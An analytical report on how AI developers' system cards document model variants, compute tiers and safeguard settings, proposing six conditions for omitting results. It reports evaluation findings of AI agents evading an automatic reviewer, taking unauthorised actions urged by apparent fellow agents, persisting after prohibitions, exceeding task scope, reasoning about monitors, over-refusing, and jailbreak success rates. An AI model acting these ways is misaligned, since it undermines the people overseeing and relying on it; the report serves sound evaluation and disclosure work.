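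OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved security professionals a version of its models with weaker safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw) under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. On a broader set of advanced cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5% under Daybreak Blue. A result without filters is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary subscriber gets, but it may be close to what an approved user gets on some tasks.

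### The shared card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic built its 319-page card of 9 June 2026 around this difference. The card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as "two configurations" of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that Mythos 5 went first to selected partners.

Besides blocking answers, Fable 5's extra safeguards redirect some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that this happens for a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions. Customers who ask those questions get answers from Opus while paying for Fable.

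Fable's score on a test is therefore a blend of two models' scores. If the safeguards send a share f of the questions to Opus, and the two models score p and q on the questions they receive, the overall score is

(1 − f) × p + f × q

Suppose Mythos would get 80% of the questions right and Opus 60%, and Fable sends 40% of the questions to Opus. Fable would then score 72%. Mythos's 80% is the right figure for judging what the weights can do, but an ordinary customer would see 72%.

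Anthropic used its results for Mythos 5 as a proxy for Fable 5's conduct. Its automated alignment assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. This argument is stronger than most proxy claims because the model that takes over from Fable also had a similar result. It is weaker for long tasks that switch models partway through, which neither model's result covers.

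Covering both configurations in one document saves readers from piecing together two cards, but the labels have to be right. Two days after publication, Anthropic issued corrections changing "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. If Anthropic can mix up its own two versions, readers can too. Anthropic kept the arrangement in its card of 1 September, which covers both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

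### Comparison scores that change

Readers need comparison models to interpret a score. Astra scored 39.0% on a new test of attacks on browser software, but readers can't tell whether that is alarming until they see that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Comparisons can also show that a new model has become worse at something, or that it adds little to what attackers can already get.

But the comparison model may have been at a disadvantage. In the browser test, each attempt ended after 300 turns. According to a footnote in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, this limit held Sol back, and Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score was about three and a half times that figure, compared with seven times Sol's score in the table.

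OpenAI warns that older models' scores may differ from those at launch, and the difference can be large. Its GPT-5 card listed gpt-5-thinking at 46.2% on HealthBench Hard. Eight months later, its GPT-5.5 card listed GPT-5 at 34.7% on the same benchmark.

OpenAI had started to adjust for length, because long answers tend to score better. It now deducts 3.92 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5's answers averaged 2,880 characters, so the deduction was

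3.92 × (2,880 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 6.9 points

Without the deduction, GPT-5 would have scored 41.6%, which still leaves 4.6 points unexplained. OpenAI had updated its version of the benchmark and may also have updated the model, and readers can't separate the two effects. Comparing GPT-5.5's 31.5% with the figure from GPT-5's launch gives a drop of almost 15 points, but the drop within the newer table is only 3.2 points.

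A comparison model's score can also change within one card. When OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra card in September, it also updated some of its alignment tests. One of these tests checks whether a model tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 5% in the main text and 7.3% in the new appendix. Astra never tried to get around the block in either version, so the main conclusion did not change.

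A customer deciding whether to upgrade needs the older model's current score. Someone tracking how fast a dangerous capability is growing needs the launch version's score under today's testing methods. A developer that keeps its old weights could test both versions and date each result.

### Which models belong in the tables

Comparing a public model with the developer's stronger, unreleased model can show how far behind the public one is. Anthropic's cards for some Claude Opus models include results for Mythos Preview, and readers could find the rest of its results in its own card.

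OpenAI's card for Astra mostly compares it with weaker GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI was already running the stronger mathematics model by then, so readers who took Astra as a sign of the company's most advanced work would have underestimated that work. Adding a column for the mathematics model might have made Astra look modest without giving readers any safety results for the stronger model. A dated row for the main dangerous capabilities would still have been useful.

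The case for giving the higher-compute tier its own column is stronger, because customers can buy it. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra Pro in the launch post but left it out of the post's benchmark tables, and it usually leaves Pro scores out of the safety tables in its cards too.

A system card should include results for competitors' models when the developer argues that its own model adds little risk. An attacker will use whichever model works best, so the right baseline is the most capable one available from any developer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's long simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and that the highest success recorded was three of ten. OpenAI doesn't name the model that achieved the higher result. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck, but naming the model would have let readers check whether it was already publicly available.

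Testing a rival's model fairly is hard. OpenAI included several Claude models in Astra's launch tables, and the footnotes show that the column for Fable 5.1 describes more than one system:

- On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, the Fable score comes from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.
- On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI used Opus 5 where Anthropic's safeguards refused.
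- On three life-science benchmarks, OpenAI left Fable out because it refused most of the questions.

Each choice is defensible. Mythos is the right comparison for ExploitGym, because OpenAI also ran Astra without its production safeguards on that test. Astra scored 42.4% and Mythos 30.4%, and ordinary customers can't get either model in the form tested. But someone who reads down the column will imagine one product with all these scores, when no such product is sold.

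OpenAI included results that favoured its competitors. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. A table in which the developer's own model always scores highest should make readers wonder what results the developer left out.

Safeguards can change a comparison too. The table below combines results from the Astra card and the launch post. The "confirmation policy" sets out when the model should ask the user for approval, and "Auto-review" is the automatic reviewer described above.

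| Test and safeguard | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes in office tasks, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| The same, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Computer-use safety test, no Auto-review | 22.0% | 2.4% | 9.2 |
| The same, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.4 |

Astra is better in every row, but the safeguards helped Sol much more because Sol had more mistakes to prevent. The rows without safeguards are better evidence about training. The confirmation policy is on by default, so the improvement is smaller for customers who keep the default settings.

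### Headline scores and safety results from different versions

A developer can advertise a score from one version of a model and publish safety results for another. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the preview scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the foundation measured 53% at the medium setting. OpenAI had told the foundation that the released o3 was a different model. OpenAI's safety card described the released model, not the preview that earned the higher scores.

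That same month, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model's high ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers without knowing which is which. The ranking came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which Meta mentioned in small print. The version people could download later ranked far lower. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. The experimental version may also have differed in ways that matter for safety, since a model trained to please voters might flatter users more.

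OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (or scaffold). The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers during a long task.

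The foundation treats Astra's 62.7% as the score to compare with other models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, so Astra leads by about 32 points on that score and about 70 on the advertised 99.9%. But OpenAI says its harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and doesn't target this test. If customers can use those settings, 99.9% may better indicate the performance they will get.

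It would then also be the more relevant setting for safety tests. An agent that remembers more of a long task may be better both at carrying out a long cyberattack and at remembering what its user has forbidden. To interpret the safety results, readers need to know whether OpenAI used the same memory features in those tests.

OpenAI's launch scores are also the highest achieved at any reasoning effort, and picking the highest score counts some random variation as ability. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and extra effort makes no difference. Its score will typically vary by about five points between runs. If the developer tests five effort levels and publishes the best result, the published score will average almost 56%. Extra effort often does help, so some of the gain may be real, and publishing the score at every level would let readers judge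 how much.

Corrections can leave a card and its launch post with different numbers. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results in the card because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. The card now gives 64.7% on HealthBench Professional, while the launch post gives 63.4%, presumably the old figure. The mistake had made Astra look slightly worse, so OpenAI had nothing to gain from leaving the old figure in the post.

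## What an adequate justification for an omission has to show

Developers can find a fair amount of published advice on how to report a test, but very little on when they may skip one. Even the advice on reporting is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft US government guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

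### What reporting standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and two of the eight authors work at METR. Several of the standard's 28 criteria concern model variants. A developer should state which version it tested and whether that version is identical to the one it released. If it tested only other versions, it should estimate how much their capabilities differ from the released model's. It should also list the safeguards that were active, give the limits on time or tokens, and report results under other conditions or state that it has none.

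McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model, Apex 2.7. It scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% when it also gets more resources and is scored on the best of five answers. A table like this would show readers roughly how much a higher-compute tier adds.

However, a developer can meet the standard without showing that an omission was justified. McCaslin and colleagues accept "a brief qualitative description" as an estimate of the difference between versions, so a sentence calling the released model slightly more capable might be enough. They also say they assess only the quality of reporting, so a card can get full marks even if the developer's tests and conclusions are badly flawed.

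Government guidance puts more emphasis on settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper advises evaluators to report reasoning effort beside each result, record whether safeguards were on, and work out before they start how many questions they need. It is meant for outside evaluators and doesn't cover tests of agents or safeguards, but developers could easily apply it to their own question-and-answer tests.

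*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), adds that evaluators should explain how far their results generalise. For example, a score from one attempt per question may not hold when someone asks the same question in hundreds of ways.

The guidance closest to the reasoning behind proxy claims comes from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group of leading AI developers. It describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer infers a new model's risk by comparing it with a model it has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer considered safe to release, it is probably safe too. The Forum also recommends consistent testing methods across models and enough statistical power to detect meaningful differences.

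That inference works for a weaker version of the tested model, but a higher-compute tier will usually score higher, so the developer needs to know by how much.

### How real cards compare with the standards

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the paper's summary, at least one report was at least partly adequate. No report met the other seven. Results also varied within OpenAI's o3 report, which at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 on a set of long questions about biological risk.

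Two of the missing items matter a great deal for variants. No report fully described how the developer drew out the model's abilities, including the prompts, scaffolds and computing power it used, so readers couldn't judge whether a stronger setting would have done much better. The developers also didn't specify what evidence would have changed their conclusions.

All three scorers had helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. They chose companies that were among the most open. The reports came out before STREAM, so the gaps don't mean developers ignored it.

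*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could connect published safety results to the models that nine companies were serving. Six of the nine compared safety results for variants released together, so covering more than one variant is already common. Only Anthropic named the exact saved version it had tested, but some of its dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal versions. No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in the card. One person scored the evidence and another audited it without rescoring, so a second scorer might have reached slightly different counts.

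### Six conditions

Critics and developers agree on more than their arguments suggest. Miles Brundage wanted OpenAI to say plainly why it had skipped an assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz wanted the higher tier's results on the charts, and the UK lawmakers wanted safety reports to be ready when the public gets access. OpenAI already accepts that it should test Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risk. Combined with the reporting standards, these positions suggest six conditions for leaving a variant's results out of a card:

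1. The developer names the variant.
2. It explains how the variant differs from the version it tested.
3. It gives evidence that the results carry over.
4. It tests the variant directly if the standard model is near a capability threshold.
5. It publishes all this by the time people can use the variant.
6. It lets someone outside the company check the claim.

The conditions also work for smaller models and updates. For a model used only inside the company, the deadline would run from when staff begin using it widely.

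### Naming the variant and explaining the difference

If a developer doesn't mention a variant, readers can't tell whether the developer tested it, decided that testing was unnecessary, or forgot about it. Readers had this problem with GPT-5.4 Pro. Naming a variant takes one sentence, so developers rarely have a good excuse for leaving it out.

The best objection to listing every version is that there are too many. A model with three sizes, five effort levels and three sets of filters has 45 combinations. A developer could reasonably name every version that it sells separately or that its staff use widely, and describe the remaining settings as ranges, such as "all effort levels from low to maximum".

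The developer has to explain how the omitted model or tier differs from the one it tested, because the difference determines which results might change. Longer reasoning may raise test scores, while weaker filters mainly change what users can get the model to do. "Uses more compute" is too vague an explanation, since it could mean one long attempt or 32 short ones.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests looking at how a model changes the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of a harmful act, or the expertise needed to carry it out. This is useful for a tier like Pro, whose built-in scaffold can reduce the expertise a user needs.

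Developers can fairly object that the number of attempts and the method for choosing among them are trade secrets. Reed and colleagues suspect that commercial value is one reason reports omit such details. They suggest publishing as much as possible and giving the rest to an independent party, which can confirm publicly that the testing followed good practice. For instance, a developer could publish "between 4 and 16 parallel attempts" and give the exact number only to that party.

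### Evidence that results carry over

Sharing weights with the standard model isn't enough to justify omitting results for a higher-compute tier. The developer can also report the share of problems the standard model solves at least once in repeated attempts, a curve of scores across effort levels, or a direct comparison of both versions on a sample of questions.

The evidence has to match the claim, so the developer needs a separate comparison for refusals. This may take only a few hundred prompts. If the higher tier gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate on similar prompts is below about 1%.

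A comparison also has to be able to detect a difference. OpenAI's o3 report gives the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a multiple-choice virology test. When SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, where they had to identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have reached the point where better models no longer score higher. A developer using such a test could honestly but wrongly conclude that its higher tier adds nothing.

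This condition requires the developer to run a small test on a variant to justify not evaluating it fully. The strongest objection is that testing a variant to justify not testing it seems circular, but a full evaluation can include weeks of expert work, long cyber exercises and trials with novices. A few hundred questions that a computer can grade take much less work, and the results can show whether the rest is necessary.

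### How many questions a check needs

Suppose the standard model gets 80% of questions right and the developer wants to know whether the higher tier does better. A common choice is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of questions needed is then roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × V / d²

where d is the difference to detect, written as a fraction, and V measures how much the difference varies from question to question. The constant 7.85 comes from the two error rates and equals (1.96 + 0.84)².

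If each version answers its own set of questions and the higher tier's true score is 85%, then

V = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2875

and n ≈ 7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.05² ≈ 900 for each version. A ten-point difference needs only about 200, because d is squared.

The developer needs far fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones, because much of the variation comes from some questions being harder than others, and this cancels out in the comparison. Suppose the higher tier alone is right on 10% of the questions, and the standard model alone is right on 5%. Then V = 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and about 460 questions are enough to detect the five-point gap.

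However, finding no significant difference doesn't establish a proxy claim. Under the same assumptions, a test with 60 questions, like OpenAI's on tacit knowledge in biology, would detect a real five-point gap only about 17% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" on a test that small is weak evidence that no such gap exists.

It would be better for the developer to decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. The claim passes if the top of the 95% confidence interval for the higher tier's score minus the standard model's is below the acceptable gap. Suppose the two versions are equally good but disagree on 10% of questions, with each right on half of those. The variance of the per-question score difference, V, is then 0.10.

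| Purpose and design | Five points | Ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a gap, with separate questions for each version | 900 per version | 200 per version |
| Detect a gap, with the same questions for both | 460 | 150 |
| Rule out a gap this large, with the same questions for both | 310 | 80 |

These figures are approximate and assume one scored answer per question. Asking the same 60 questions ten times would provide weaker evidence than asking 600 different questions, because the 60 might not cover the topics where extra reasoning helps most.

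### Testing directly near a threshold

To decide whether the standard model is near a capability threshold, the developer should look at that model's score, s, the largest gain it can't rule out for the higher tier, g, and the score that would trigger further action, T. If

s + g ≥ T

then a proxy claim isn't good enough, and the developer should run the full set of tests for that risk on the higher tier.

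This gives "near" a meaning that doesn't depend entirely on the developer's judgement, provided the developer sets T beforehand. STREAM asks developers to state which scores would count for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Developers usually combine several tests with expert opinion, so there may be no single T. They can still list the results that would make them test the variant directly.

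A developer may justify skipping the test by applying the stricter safeguards to both versions. OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards to both in biology with GPT-5. This is a sensible way to make a release decision, and much better than waiting for perfect evidence. But the test result can still matter if the higher tier is approaching the next threshold or produces more dangerous answers that the safeguards must catch. A developer that skips the test for this reason should say so, and it still needs evidence that the safeguards work on the higher tier.

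### Publishing by launch

The reason for this deadline is the one that applied to Google's previews: people can use and misuse a variant from its first day.

Developers may object that a fixed deadline encourages rushed work. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that teams often run and review these evaluations under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. Delaying a release also makes people wait longer for a useful product. A developer could reduce both problems by completing the tests that decide whether the release is safe before launch, and publishing a dated list of any remaining tests that only add detail. If it can't yet rule out that the higher tier crosses a threshold, it can release the standard version first.

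A variant can also change after launch. If a developer doubled the number of parallel attempts behind a product without changing its name, the original comparison would be out of date. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies disclose changes to computing budgets, filters, routing and similar components within a fixed period. They would require a full new evaluation only if a change raised capabilities or altered refusals by more than a set amount. This seems about right, since repeating the full evaluation after every adjustment would be impractical.

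### Letting outsiders check

An outsider needs to know exactly which version to test. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives results for gpt-5-thinking, while OpenAI's API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the card doesn't connect the two. If an outside test produced a different refusal rate, nobody could tell whether OpenAI's result was wrong or the model had changed.

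Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from its files. The code changes if the files do, so testers can confirm later that they are using the same version. This shows that better labelling is possible. But a hash of the weights alone wouldn't reveal a change in filters or in the number of attempts, so the developer would also need to record the settings of a higher-compute tier.

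Contracts can also prevent researchers from checking a proxy claim. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they sampled restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad rules about competing products that could cover it. They recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. A developer could solve most of the problem immediately by giving researchers written permission to test every variant that a proxy claim covers.

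The best objection to full disclosure is that some details are dangerous to publish. Test questions about making a weapon can teach people how to make one, and a description of a successful jailbreak can help others repeat it. Publishing a test can also put its answers in later models' training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore proposes three levels of disclosure, and Canada's guidance similarly distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer.

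STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent party and includes a statement from that party. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) also recognises that third-party assessments can help confirm a developer's safety claims. STREAM's compromise is fair as long as the independent party checks the comparison itself. A statement that it "reviewed the approach" would add little. Most of what readers need, such as the name of a variant, the number of questions or the size of the difference, would tell attackers almost nothing.

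### Expense and length

The accidental run of GPT-5.2 Pro on biology questions cost about $6,000, which a leading developer can afford for a product it sells to the public. Cost is a much more serious obstacle for long agent tasks, and few cyber ranges have close to the 310 scenarios needed to rule out a five-point gap. In these cases, a developer would have to use fewer tasks, admit that its estimate is rough, and rely more on safeguards. The government network's guidance treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, so developers have no agreed minimum to cite.

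Adding more variants could also make cards worse. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, and a warning about an untested tier would help few customers if it appeared on page 240. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes concise evaluation summaries, partly because current reports are hard to use. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that presents the same records differently to researchers and other readers. The system covers 5,816 models, so the format can at least work on a large scale.

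STREAM, by contrast, requires the relevant information to be in one document. That rule would prevent the chain of references in Google's Flash cards, but it also makes documents longer. To keep a longer document easy to read, a developer can put a short scope statement on the first page and the supporting tables at the back.

### An example scope statement

The company, models and results in this illustration are invented:

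> *This is only an illustration.* This card covers Alder 2 (version alder-2-2026-11-03) and Alder 2 Extended, both released today. Extended uses the same weights and filters but makes eight separate attempts at each request, and a second model chooses the answer. Larkfield AI ran its full tests on Alder 2. It also gave both versions the same 500 biology questions, counting refusals as wrong. Alder 2 scored 72.0% and Extended scored 73.4%, a difference of 1.4 points (95% confidence interval: −1.3 to 4.1). Larkfield had decided beforehand to run its full biology tests on Extended if it couldn't rule out a five-point gain, or if such a gain could bring the score to 80%. Neither condition applied, so it didn't run them. In cybersecurity, Alder 2 solved 8 of 20 tasks, close to the trigger of 10 for stricter safeguards. Larkfield therefore ran the full cyber tests on Extended, which solved 11,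 and both versions now have the stricter safeguards. Extended gave no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests. Larkfield has not tested it for flattery or on tasks longer than eight hours, and makes no claim about either. An independent laboratory repeated the biology comparison using the released versions, and researchers may test both. Larkfield will update this statement if it changes the number of attempts or the way Extended chooses an answer.

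The biology interval comes from 27 questions that only Extended answered correctly and 20 that only Alder 2 answered correctly. A critic could still argue that the five-point limit is too high, or that counting refusals as wrong understates Extended's capability. Larkfield could address the second objection by publishing both versions' refusal rates on the 500 questions.

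## How disclosure differs between laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish cards for their main models, but they treat related variants differently. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), all three released new flagships within ten days in November 2026. OpenAI covered both of its models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

The table below uses each company's newest flagship card by default. Where a cell names an older model, that model's card is the latest clear example of the practice.

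| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest flagship card | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, models released 9 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, "updated" 13 October 2026 |
| Card at launch | Yes, and at the limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Policy is to publish one with each major release | Usually, but not for the Deep Think upgrade of February 2026 |
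| Higher-compute tier | Mostly infers Pro's results from the standard model | Reports some scores by effort setting | Ran most dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode |
| Smaller models and updates | In a shared card or an appendix | Usually a card for each model | A card for each, often relying on an earlier model's dangerous-capability results |
| Internal use | A section on safeguards | Start date and incidents for Mythos Preview | Launch remarks about Gemini 4 Carbon |
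| Reasons for omissions | Given for some tests | Given for Fable 5's conduct | Usually a comparison with a model already tested |

Google's information on internal use comes from a launch statement by Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* quotes him as saying that Google's teams had seen Carbon "run for days" on hard engineering problems. The statement is useful to customers, but it doesn't cover whether the model did anything it shouldn't have during those runs.

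OpenAI has the best recent record on the timing of disclosure. At the US government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, the day that preview began, and another card on 9 July, when the public got access. Outsiders therefore had almost two weeks to read about the model before they could use it. During that time, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the first card in *GPT-5.6*, calling it a light read and complaining that OpenAI leaves out a lot that Anthropic includes.

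Google also released Carbon in stages, first to selected cybersecurity experts, then to more partners, and then to subscribers on its most expensive plan and paying API customers. A promise to publish "at launch" is ambiguous when a release has three stages. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 is a good way to resolve this, because even the first partners can misuse a model or have it misbehave on their systems.

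### How the Astra card grew

In December 2025, OpenAI documented GPT-5.2 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which described the safety approach as "largely the same" as before and referred readers to the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI started adding new models and products to the original card instead. That card's change log has six entries between 9 and 29 September 2026. Some correct or clarify results, one adds an appendix on the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another adds one on dots, the always-on agents that run on Astra.

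The log also records that on 9 September OpenAI removed a chart about metagaming because it thought the chart was confusing. Metagaming is when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Readers can at least see that the chart was removed, but they would need an old copy to see the chart itself.

The appendix on Sol and Luna is good evidence against using a flagship model's results to represent the other models in its family. OpenAI tested each model with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, without the filters it uses in production. The table gives the share of attacks in which each model refused to provide unsafe help.

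| Type of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

On high-risk biology, Astra failed 2.7% of the time and Luna 26.2%. A reader who had only Astra's figures would have badly overestimated the resistance of Luna, the cheap model. OpenAI designed the prompts to break earlier models, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, and all three GPT-6 models did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna beat Sol on cyber attacks, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse too much.

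The models also behaved differently. In one test, the model can come across a message board where what appear to be fellow agents encourage it to do something unauthorised. Among runs where the model found the board, GPT-6 Sol took the unauthorised action in 11%, while Astra and Luna never did. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 52%. Astra's result doesn't hold for GPT-6 Sol, even though OpenAI trained both on the same types of data.

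OpenAI gave a reason for one of the tests it skipped. It didn't run its tests for Critical biological capability on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test at the High level. This is a decent argument because the comparison covers the relevant risk. However, the appendix doesn't list GPT-5.6 Sol's scores beside Luna's, so readers have to look them up.

A model's general ranking still isn't a perfect guide. GPT-6 Sol did run the Critical tests, and it scored slightly higher than the more capable Astra on two of the four:

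| Test | Critical threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells still package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Predicting the effect of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Predicting which cells some coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Predicting how viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

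The two differences in Sol's favour are tiny and probably noise, and both models are well short of the thresholds. But if Astra had been just below a threshold, it would have been risky to assume that Sol was further away.

OpenAI gave a weaker reason for another omission. It left Luna out of the tests of whether a model can control what appears in its chain of thought, "in line with previous system cards", but didn't explain the original decision. The tests matter because developers watch the chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour, and results varied a lot among the GPT-6 models. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about its own chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 23.2% for Sol.

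In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol High in cybersecurity, below Critical. Eight weeks later, it rated GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Sol is the smaller model and, by TecAdmin's prices, costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI had treated it as a small update to a cheap model and reused the old rating, it would have missed the most important change.

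OpenAI also gave the two 6.2 models separate ratings for AI self-improvement. Astra was the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach High, and Sol did not reach it. One card can cover two models clearly if the developer reports separate results where they differ.

### Dots and the effect of persistence

Dots have the same weights as Astra but run in a different harness, with a cloud computer for each agent, access to the user's email and other accounts, and a time budget that specifies how long the agent should keep working. OpenAI says the appendix supplements Astra's results with tests of the risks from proactive, long-running work.

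In one experiment, OpenAI sent each agent 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks that tried to get it to leak information, forward mail or divert payments. OpenAI ran this 100 times and recorded no successful attacks. With only 100 runs, the true share of runs with a successful attack could still be as high as about 3%.

Several results carried over from Astra. OpenAI gave the model simulated time budgets ranging from 4 minutes to a year and measured how often it persisted with an action after a warning had prohibited it. The rate was 17.2% at 4 minutes and 15.0% at a year, compared with 17.4% at the maximum reasoning budget. OpenAI cautions that the drop at a year may only mean the model was doing less.

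One result would have been invisible in the tests of Astra alone. OpenAI gave the agent a first task, several related tasks, and then a final task, often changing what it was authorised to do along the way without telling it. With five tasks in the middle, the agent exceeded its scope in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of episodes. With ten, it did so in 19.7%. If every task carried the same independent risk, moving from seven tasks in total to twelve would have raised the rate to

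1 − (1 − 0.086)^(12/7) ≈ 14%

The risk per task may grow as tasks accumulate, though chance is hard to rule out without the number of episodes. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, only violations such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. But an always-on agent will face far more than twelve tasks.

OpenAI relied on GPT-6 Astra's existing results for biological and cyber capability. This makes sense for the cybersecurity classification, because Astra is already at Critical, the highest level. In biology, Astra is only at High, so a long time budget could in principle change the classification. The appendix has no entry for AI self-improvement, where Astra was below High and where working continuously for days seems most likely to help. One sentence on why OpenAI didn't expect it to help would have been enough to let others judge the reasoning.

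Despite that gap, the appendix is OpenAI's best example of how to document a variant that shares its weights with another model. It identifies what changed, reports tests of what the change might affect, and refers to the main card for the rest. OpenAI could write a similar but much shorter appendix for each Pro tier.

### Effort and parallel compute at Anthropic

Anthropic lets customers choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. Claude Opus 5 has five settings (low, medium, high, xhigh and max). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, a higher setting can cost more and perform worse.

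Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first reported that Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected "max" to "high". As with Deep Think's cyber results, testing only the top setting would have understated what the model could do. Anyone trying to repeat the result would also need to know the correct setting.

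Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, goes into more detail. It has sections on how extra test-time compute and multiple agents working together affect results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Another section covers reasoning effort on DeepSearchQA, a second search benchmark. All of these are in the part of the card on general capabilities, alongside mathematics and finance. They give readers some idea of how the model scales, but improvement at web search doesn't necessarily mean improvement at hacking, so readers would want the same curves for dangerous capabilities.

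Anthropic has also advertised scores from setups that it didn't sell. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified in an ordinary run and 79.4% with parallel test-time compute, which is about a quarter fewer failures. For the higher score, Anthropic sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke the software's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick from the rest.

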